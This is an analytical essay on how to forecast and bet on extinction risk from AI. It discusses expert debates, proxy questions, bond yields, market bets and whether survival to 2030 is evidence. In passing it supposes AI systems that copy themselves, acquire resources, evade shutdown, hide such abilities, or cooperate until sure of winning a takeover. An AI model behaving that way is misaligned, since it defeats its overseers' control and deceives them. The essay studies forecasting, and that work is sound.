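Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for the best proxy questions. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, all experts. The two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their definition of existential catastrophe was close to extinction. It covered either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output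 below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Almost nobody changed their mind during the debate. The concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for proxy questions and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated the chance of a Yes and the danger if the answer was Yes. The researchers calculated the danger if the answer was No. The table shows medians for some of the questions that settle by 2030.

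| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of Yes | Concerned: danger after Yes / No | Sceptics: chance of Yes | Sceptics: danger after Yes / No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the danger | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
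| The median superforecaster's estimate of the danger reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI changes the result of a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% / 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% / 0.11% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
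| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is the median answer to its question. The median can come from a different person for each question, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would.

The question about copying and shutdown narrowed the gap between the two sides the most, though only slightly. In one typical pair, a sceptic under the alias Blake put the danger at 0.2% and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. After a No, Yael would drop to 19.4%. After a Yes, she would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening their disagreement. A No was more likely, and by the study's measure, learning the answer would on average reduce their 22.7-point gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points.

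Each side would learn most by 2030 if its own kind of expert changed their minds. The typical sceptic wouldn't move at all if alignment researchers became half as worried. The researchers who ran the study think participants took a change of mind as a sign of new evidence only if they trusted the judgement of the people changing it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study sided with the superforecasters, arguing that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with good records. The commenter would have felt quite different if the superforecasters had gone up to even 1% or 2%.

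These questions are bad ones to bet on because a bettor could influence the answer. A famous alignment researcher with money on the result could announce a lower estimate.

Participants may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. The concerned group often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. But three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project said one reason was the growing attention to AI regulation or to the risk generally, and one of them went from 60% to 30%.

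Neither side expected to learn much from AI's advances in mathematics. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The concerned group's median estimate of the danger was 20% if this happened and 23.8% if it didn't. The sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. AI has improved a lot at mathematics since 2023, so it would be interesting to ask both groups again.

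### Questions from interviews

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a different way of finding questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking which plausible events would greatly change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and what they would look for next if such an event happened. The answers formed a branching diagram for each person, and the researchers turned the branches into 75 questions with precise rules.

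Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. A question scored well if a reasonably likely answer would change their forecasts a lot. The researchers compared each score with that of a perfect oracle that would reveal whether AI will cause extinction. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites the same way.

Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, gave 6.3% of the oracle's information. The second best gave 3.6% and was about AI systems taking away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a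 machine will pass the Turing test gave 0.27%.

The popular questions were mostly about how fast AI is improving, while a larger share of the questions from the interviews were about alignment and actual harm. Forecasting sites could therefore do much better by asking about different things. But only eight people were interviewed, they made many of their forecasts very quickly, and all of them were relatively sceptical. Even their best question would remove very little of their uncertainty.

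Later work has used far more forecasters. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the 2023 debate in the journal *Risk Analysis*, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more useful to a bettor. Its experts see much more danger if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so the pace of progress looks like a much better proxy for extinction risk than the 2023 study suggested.

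The panel's scenarios are too vague for a betting contract, because somebody would have to decide whether AI matched the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some of its other forecasts use official statistics. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Two people could easily bet on that number, but they would lose information by using cybercrime losses as a measure of AI progress, and more by using AI progress as a measure of extinction risk.

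### Betting on protective policy

In a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, a pessimist bets that governments will act to prevent extinction, for example through a moratorium on new data centres in the United States or a serious agreement between the United States and China. The pessimist expects to live to use the winnings if governments act, and would lose the bet only in a situation where they expect to die soon anyway.

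Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 10% chance. They think they have a 90% chance of living to enjoy their money if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. They should be willing to pay up to about 17 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the moratorium passes:

(10% × 90%) ÷ (10% × 90% + 90% × 50%) = 16.7%

Someone who agrees about the 10% but sees no danger from AI would sell the ticket for anything above 10 cents, and doesn't need an opinion about extinction to do so. At 13 cents, both buyer and seller are happy. Neither has to trust the other to repay a debt years later, whereas a prepaid bet requires that trust.

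The advantage is much smaller for a less extreme pessimist. The concerned participants in the 2023 study gave a six-month pause a 5% chance of happening, and put the danger at 9% with a pause and about 22% without one. By the same formula, they should pay at most 5.8 cents for a ticket they would otherwise value at 5 cents. A trading fee could easily use up the difference.

One commenter doubted that money is always worth more after a good policy passes. If the pessimist wants to spend the winnings on preventing extinction, there is little need for the money once an effective law passes. Money is also nearly useless if no law has any chance and everyone is doomed. Money helps most in between, when a decent policy has passed or narrowly failed and more work could make the difference. The commenter couldn't tell which side of the bet that favours. A pessimist who plans to fund a campaign might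 even want to bet *against* the moratorium, to have money if it fails.

The proposal was about money for the pessimist's own use, which answers part of this objection. But another commenter pointed out that good policy might allow enough time to build a superintelligence that serves everyone, and money would then matter much less to how well people live.

These bets would also distort prices. If enough pessimists bought tickets, the price could reach 17 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 10%, which would mislead anyone who read the price as a probability. In principle, we could use the distortion to infer how much pessimists think a moratorium would improve their chance of survival. Odds of 1 to 5 (a price of 17 cents) are 1.8 times odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), and 1.8 is also the ratio of the pessimist's chances of survival with and without a moratorium, 90% and 50%. But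 we would need another source for the true chance of a moratorium, which the market was supposed to estimate.

A bet on policy also gives people a reason to interfere. A pessimist who bets $100 that there will be a moratorium in effect offers $100 to whoever takes the other side and helps to block it. The money is also tied up until the deadline, so it can't pay for lobbying in the meantime. This hardly matters with $100, but a pessimist with $10 million to stake should probably fund a campaign for the moratorium instead.

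### When a disaster makes extinction less likely

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two successive AI disasters. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and the second, within three years, had to kill at least 100,000 or cause $10 billion in damage. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37% when they had ten minutes to think. It was 17% when they had about an hour, down from the 25% they had started with. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

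Both reactions make sense. Two disasters would be strong evidence that AI is dangerous, but they would also frighten governments into acting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is the dangerous kind, which has a 60% chance of causing a modest disaster by 2028. The harmless kind has a 10% chance of causing one by accident. Dangerous AI has a 50% chance of going on to kill everyone, or 10% if a disaster leads governments to impose controls.

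| | AI is the dangerous kind | Extinction, if governments ignore the disaster | Extinction, if they impose controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a disaster | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| After no disaster | 10% | 5% | 5% |

If governments respond to the disaster, it hardly changes the chance of extinction, which is 6% after a disaster and 5% without one. If they ignore it, the chance is six times as high after a disaster as without one. A pessimist who bet on the disaster would win in both cases and would have good reason to feel vindicated about AI, but the bet alone wouldn't show which case applied.

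Even a laboratory test result can be read as evidence for or against the risk. One concerned participant, under the alias Ume, would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to do all this would probably hide it, so one that demonstrated it openly was probably on our side.

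The same reasoning makes a No result hard to interpret. Several years without a warning disaster wouldn't reassure someone who expects AI to behave well until it can take over. That person should refuse to bet that such a disaster will happen, however high their p(doom) is.

The superforecasters' favourite question in *Conditional Trees* deals with part of the problem by requiring both that many people die and that the response is ineffectual. That makes it harder to settle, because somebody has to judge the response, and the two sides of the bet are likely to disagree about that too.

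## Do interest rates and share prices already reflect the risk?

In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the interest rate on 30-year loans to the American government should reveal something about whether investors expect AI to kill everyone, because such a loan is a bet on survival.

People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. The same is true of people who expect to be much richer soon, because they need the money more now than they will later. Both groups would lend less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. So if investors expect powerful AI soon, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should rise whether they think it will be wonderful or deadly.

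The chance of extinction affects a saver's choice between investing money and spending it today, whereas it cancels out for traders on a prediction market. A saver who spends the money on a holiday now will have had the holiday even if extinction follows.

### The equation

Economists call the basic relationship the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *h* + *σ* × *g*

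Here *r* is the real interest rate, and *ρ* is impatience, or how much people prefer a dollar now to a dollar next year even if they are sure to be alive and no richer then. The yearly risk of extinction is *h*, and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption. *σ* measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If *σ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them.

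Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth without powerful AI at 1.8%, which gives a real rate of 2.8%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises this to 3.8%, and a 10% risk raises it to 12.8%. Adding the terms slightly understates the effect, because a lender with a 90% chance of survival has to divide the repayment by 0.9 to break even on average. The exact rates are 3.9% and 14.2%. Growth can have an even larger effect. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year and killed nobody, the rate would be 31%.

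A fuller version of the equation subtracts a term for uncertainty, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. Economists think fear of a disaster with survivors lowers real rates in this way, since savings would be especially valuable afterwards. Fear of a global catastrophe short of extinction could therefore push rates down while fear of extinction pushes them up.

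### Do people who expect to die save less?

The three published a longer version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which compares real rates with professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. Expected growth explained roughly a quarter of the variation in those rates, but only about 1% in a larger sample, where the three had to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds. Real rates do tend to rise with expected growth, as predicted, but most of their variation has other causes.

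The evidence on death is less direct. Nobody has measured how the risk of extinction has changed over time, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

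These studies make the mechanism plausible. Expecting extinction might reduce saving even more than expecting only one's own death, because people would have no reason to save for their children either. But for this to happen, investors would have to believe in the danger about as firmly as a patient believes a genetic test.

### What investors seemed to expect in 2023

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated how much higher it would be if investors expected transformative AI, which in their model either makes the economy grow by 30% a year or kills everyone.

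| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In the data they used, real interest rates had never gone above 5%. They concluded that the market was "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Either investors were right that it was further away, or they were wrong and somebody could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

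In the same model, the interest rate depends little on how dangerous AI is. With a 45% chance that AI arrives by 2043, raising the chance that it kills everyone on arrival from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. This is because people who expect to become much richer have almost as little reason to save as people who expect to die. After ten years of 30% growth, they would be almost 14 times as rich, and another dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them. If Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn agreed about when AI would arrive, their enormous disagreement about whether it would kill everyone would barely affect the rate.

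The effect of growth on interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI invents something people badly want and can't buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades to their lives, they might save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could stop growth from raising rates, though the risk of extinction would still raise them.

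### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. Ten-year inflation-protected government bonds also yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022, and now yield 2.95% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year yield was also about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). Chinn (2026) finds in *Is It Real?* that the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came mostly from real rates rather than expected inflation.

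If AI explained the whole increase since 2022, the chance of transformative AI within 20 years would be a little over 20% under the model. The dates that Lifland and colleagues gave in November imply a far higher chance. Investors as a group are not behaving as if they expect explosive growth or a high chance of extinction within a few years.

AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said that the 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought the rise since the pandemic was probably due to central banks fighting inflation. AI companies also push rates up by borrowing to build data centres. Meta alone had just issued about $27 billion in bonds. This borrowing raises rates even if the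 lenders expect AI to be an ordinary technology.

Government finances also affect interest rates. A government that borrows more usually has to pay more interest to attract enough lenders, and one that buys back its own bonds can lower yields. Halperin thinks interest rates can rule out 30% growth in the near future, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected growth of 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

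A risk of extinction by 2030 is even harder to detect. The table shows how much it should add to the yields on bonds of different lengths, assuming the 2.8% starting rate and no danger after 2030.

| Chance of extinction by the end of 2030 | Four-year bond | Ten-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.08 points | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
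| 10% | 2.7 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 7.4 points | 2.4 points |

EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the ten-year real yield on 2 December. Lange's figure, published four days later, is 0.04 points higher, a difference larger than a 0.3% chance of extinction would add. Even a 10% chance would add less to the ten-year yield than the rise since 2022, so the yield alone can't rule out a 10% chance. The yield on a four-year bond would be much more sensitive to the risk, but central banks have more influence over short-term rates than over long-term ones.

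### Bond yields around AI releases

Another approach is to look at how yields change when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American government bonds around the releases of major AI models. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

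The Ramsey rule implies that news that transformative AI is closer should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell after AI model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced changes as large about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on each side of the date, and 13% of the time using 30. The longer-lasting effect is therefore less certain.

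They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13. The fall therefore seems related to AI progress, but the simple theory predicts a rise.

Tyler Cowen posted an earlier version of the study on Marginal Revolution in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question "No". Andrews and Farboodi think investors do take the possibility seriously, because otherwise new models wouldn't affect assets with no direct connection to AI.

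In a simple model, the average release would have had to lower the yearly probability investors gave to an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. That adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, or about 59% over 30 years. This is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Alternatively, in the same model, each release could have made investors expect slower growth, with a total reduction of about 1.5 percentage points a year. Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large.

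They discuss several explanations that need neither change. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy people, who save more and so push rates down. Workers whose wages are at risk may expect to have less to spend in future. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

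In a later study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. It isn't obvious why investors' fear of extinction would fall after one kind of release and rise after the other.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changing beliefs about extreme outcomes were the only explanation. They compared ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds that pay out on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative price. The relative price of the longer bonds did change, so something else was involved. Comparing two assets can cancel out the effect of extinction risk but can't isolate it, because extinction would make every asset worthless.

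### Cowen's challenge

In a November 2023 column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) carried, Cowen wrote that "the risk of doom does not show up in market prices". He was already arguing that pessimists could profit from a period of alarm before the end, in this case by shorting the market and betting on larger price swings. To short a share, an investor borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back later at a lower price. Cowen doubted that many experienced traders were willing to make those bets.

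He has since suggested put options, which limit the buyer's loss to the price of the options. He doesn't accept a list of the shares someone owns as an answer. On Marginal Revolution, he calls those "easy bets" because someone can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them.

But a short position, like a Yes share on a prediction market, pays nothing after extinction, and share prices might rise until then. If they rose by 20% a year for the three years before extinction, someone who had shorted $10,000 of shares would have lost about $7,300.

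Many people who worry about AI expect a boom first. A writer replying to Cowen in Slow Boring reports getting mostly bullish investment advice from such people, including buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and options that pay out if the whole market rises quickly. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a similar argument, that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably make AI companies very valuable first.

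Cowen is right that we can learn little about fear of extinction from these investments, since an optimist who expects AI to cure cancer would buy the same shares. A short position would also be a poor test, because people who think AI is overhyped would take one, while someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 50% chance could sensibly avoid it.

Chow and colleagues propose shorting long-term government bonds instead, because their prices should fall if investors start to expect either a boom or extinction.

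| What happens | Short position in shares | Short position in long-term bonds |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone without warning | nothing to collect | nothing to collect |
| Visible disasters come first | probably gains for a while | could gain or lose |
| A boom comes first | probably loses | probably gains |
| AI disappoints | probably gains | probably loses |

Even the entries marked "probably" are uncertain. A boom would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today, so share prices could fall on good news. The most successful AI company might not be listed on the stock market, or a government might take it over. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic change in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around the AI releases.

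At least one prominent pessimist, Paul Christiano, had made the bond bet. Chow and colleagues mention that he had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds. Anyone who shorted long-term inflation-protected bonds when Chow and colleagues published their argument would have done well. They describe a fund whose price falls by about 20% when rates rise by one percentage point, so the rise in rates since then would have cut its price by around 27%. A short seller would have gained that much, minus the interest they had to pay. This profit would not show that investors had become more worried about AI, since rates may have risen for other reasons.

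Chow and colleagues admit that the bet fails if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds. They think anyone who relies on this objection must assume a very sudden takeover and be very sceptical about how well markets process information. I think the objection is stronger for a 2030 deadline than they allow. Someone who spots an ordinary pricing mistake can often hold the asset until it pays out and be proved right without convincing anyone, but a pessimist who has shorted a 30-year bond needs other investors to agree within four years.

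A few pessimists also can't move long-term rates much. Chow and colleagues say that asset prices roughly reflect the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose investors with 2% of the wealth believe the risk of extinction is 10% a year, and everyone else believes it is zero. The weighted average is 0.2% a year, which would raise rates by about 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves rates.

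Many large investors don't trade on beliefs about extinction. Pension funds and insurers hold long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised to make decades from now. On 24 September the Treasury tried to buy back as much as $6 billion of bonds and didn't receive enough offers. Kotok suspects that the owners didn't want to sell because they had matched the bonds to long-term obligations. A pension fund in that position will keep its 30-year bonds even if its manager thinks humanity will be extinct before the pensions are due.

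## What would survival to 2030 show about who was right?

If people are still alive on 1 January 2030, Bryan Caplan will win both of his bets. Survival would be weaker evidence against the pessimists than many people will assume, because even someone who gave extinction a 36% chance thought survival was more likely, at 64%.

Take the 36% from the earlier worked example, and compare it with a view that gave extinction by the end of 2030 a 0.1% chance. If you thought the two views equally likely to be right and then found yourself alive on 1 January 2031, Bayes' rule would give:

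probability of the pessimistic view = 64% ÷ (64% + 99.9%) = 39%

The table repeats this for other estimates, and for someone who began 90% sure of the pessimistic view.

| Pessimistic view's chance of extinction by the end of 2030 | Confidence in it after survival, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 36% | 39% | 85% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

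Survival to 2030 would be a single outcome, and it would make only forecasts well above 50% look bad. Assuming a constant hazard rate, Evan Hubinger's forecast comes to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and survival would lower confidence in that figure only from 50% to 49%.

Extinction would be far stronger evidence than survival. It is 360 times as likely on the 36% view as on the 0.1% view, so it would raise the probability that the 36% view is right from 50% to 99.7%, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

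### Whether superintelligence has arrived

The 36% combined a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive with a forecast of how dangerous it would be, and survival could be evidence against either. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is only about the danger. To test that part, we can compare two people who agree about arrival dates but disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, with one putting the chance at 90% and the other at 1%. A third person initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. The delays come from the earlier table of arrival years.

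| Situation at the end of 2030 | Chance of being alive, if the danger is 90% | Chance of being alive, if it is 1% | Confidence in the 90% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence yet | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| It arrived during 2030 | 50.5% | 99.5% | 34% |
| It arrived during 2027 | 14.5% | 99.1% | 13% |

If nobody has built superintelligence by 2030, both people expected to survive in that case, so the third person has no direct evidence about which of them is right. There might be a small indirect effect, since a pessimist who was badly wrong about the date may deserve less trust about the danger, and a later arrival gives researchers longer to make superintelligence safer. But someone who always thought superintelligence was deadly and decades away would have been right so far, as would someone who expected governments to ban it, if they had.

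Even if superintelligence has arrived by 2030, how much survival counts against a pessimist depends on how quickly they expected it to act. Suppose it arrived at the end of 2028 and the pessimist expected a median delay of six months. Two years without extinction would then lower credence in the 90% view from 50% to about 13%. If they expected a delay of ten years, the same two years would lower it only to 47%. A pessimist who expects AI to cooperate until it is sure of winning should say how long that might take, because otherwise no period of peace would count as evidence against their view.

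Some sceptics are also less optimistic about the long run than their short-run forecasts suggest. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, discussed the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years, such as a halving of the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Since they disagreed mostly about timing, survival to 2030 would fit what both groups expect.

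### Would Yudkowsky admit he was wrong?

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who called Yudkowsky and Soares's case unfalsifiable, tried to describe a situation that would count against it. In his Manifold question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would say publicly and unambiguously that his predictions of doom were wrong. He would have 24 months to do so, starting when advanced AI systems receive a larger share of world output than human workers do. If everyone dies in that time, the question resolves to N/A, so traders are betting only on what he would do if people survived. In December 2025 the price was 46%, after very little trading.

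Human survival in an automated economy would be much better evidence than survival to a particular date. But Barnett's threshold doesn't quite match the thesis, because it counts any system at least as generally capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as advanced AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence. If a large number of fairly ordinary systems ran the economy, Yudkowsky could consistently refuse to recant. The income test could also miss an automated economy. AI might do most of the work so cheaply that its share of world output stayed below that of human workers, and the 24 months would never begin.

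The question also depends on both whether Yudkowsky is wrong and whether he would say so. A No could mean that he was too stubborn to accept the evidence or that he had a good reason to reject it.

### Saying beforehand what would count

A pessimist can avoid this kind of argument by publishing each part of their estimate with a year attached. If superintelligence arrives on schedule and nothing terrible happens, they were probably wrong about how dangerous it is or how soon the harm would follow. If it arrives late, they were wrong about when it would arrive. They can also state in advance what their estimate would be after a particular observation, as participants in the 2023 debate did.

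A confident pessimist can reasonably promise to become much less worried only in response to evidence they don't expect to see. Someone who puts the danger at 90% might say they will lower their estimate to 60% if AI runs most of the world's laboratories for two years and never tries to escape human control. Their estimate today has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Since none of those can be above 100%, they can give at most a 25% chance to those two peaceful years. If they think such a period is more likely than that, either the 90% is too high or they wouldn't really drop to 60%.

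Most observations before 2030 would change minds much less, as even the best questions from the 2023 debate suggest.

Repeated missed deadlines do count against a forecaster. Suppose a pessimist gives extinction a 36% chance in every four-year period and makes the forecast afresh each time. An observer who began at even odds between the pessimist and the 0.1% view would give the pessimist a 39% chance of being right after one period, 29% after two, 21% after three and 10% after five. Those five periods would take 20 years, and by then it would be hard to take the forecasts seriously.

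Someone who gave extinction by 2030 a 10% chance hasn't really missed a deadline if humanity survives, since they thought survival was much more likely. If ten pessimists relied on the same argument about computing power, their forecasts didn't fail independently. Forecasters can also reasonably change their dates when they learn something. When progress turned out slower than in *AI 2027*, two of its authors gave readers new dates to check. It would be much worse to keep repeating a phrase like Greg Colbourn's "0-5 years away" and restart the five years each time.

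### Only survivors can check

All these calculations treat survival as evidence, but nobody can observe their own species' extinction. Anyone who checks a forecast of extinction after its deadline will find that it failed, however great the danger was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate the frequency of disasters that can wipe out observers. In their main example, there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in each period, and life survives an eruption only 10% of the time. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of having one that life survives. People looking back over a long history would find eruptions in about one in 11 periods (5 out of 55). The true rate, one in two, is 5.5 times as high.

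The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it is the answer to the wrong question. It predicts what survivors would see given a known rate, but real survivors have to infer the rate from what they see. If eruptions happened in half of all periods, life would almost never last long enough for anyone to look back.

If each period has a one in two chance of an eruption, the probability that 11 periods contain exactly one eruption and that life survives it is about 1 in 1,900. If the chance is one in 11, the probability is about 1 in 26. Such a history therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 72. Survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel.

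Thomas also compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher looks for centenarians who eat one, we learn little about the diet from their long lives, because the researcher would have found a few whether or not it works. If the researcher instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reach 100, the diet looks very good. To decide which study our own survival resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the same geological record as an Earthling. She would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she has no reason to correct the record. The Earthling knows everything she knows, so he should reach the same estimate.

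The weak point is that philosophers disagree about whether I can learn something more from the fact that *I* am here, perhaps about how many observers there are. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rules for reasoning about chances, rather than make them depend on what someone who didn't know who they were should believe.

I think Thomas is right, at least about 2030. If survival could never count against a forecast of extinction, someone could predict a 99% chance of extinction every year for a thousand years and never have a reason to reconsider. People can also agree in 2026, before anyone knows whether they will survive, on how they will respond if they are alive in 2031.

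### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Survivors can learn from a failed forecast, but it's hard to reward people for making a good one. Forecasters on sites like Metaculus get a score only if humanity survives, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should say 0%, even if they are nearly certain of extinction. Under the Brier score, someone who said 36% would get a penalty of about 0.13 after survival, and someone who said 0.1% would get 0.000001. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

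Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Everyone researches the question, discusses it with their own team and submits a forecast. The organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the *other* team's median.

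If you expect the other team to try hard to find the truth, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate of the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the accurate answer a stable Schelling point, one people would settle on without talking.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another can agree on an answer without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They earn the full prize if they all write 0 without doing any work, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the careful work, they can match that person only by doing it too. The method therefore relies on choosing people who care about being right.

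In the mathematical version, each forecaster tries to maximise

*U* = −*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here *f* is her forecast, *θ* is the truth and *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts. *α* is how much she cares about the truth, *π* is the prize the organiser sets, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort *e*. If everybody's research is unbiased, her own result is her best guess of both *θ* and *f̄*, so she should report it. A larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

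By the same equation, the method can fail if everyone's research is wrong by the same amount, because *f* and *f̄* move together and nobody loses any of the prize.

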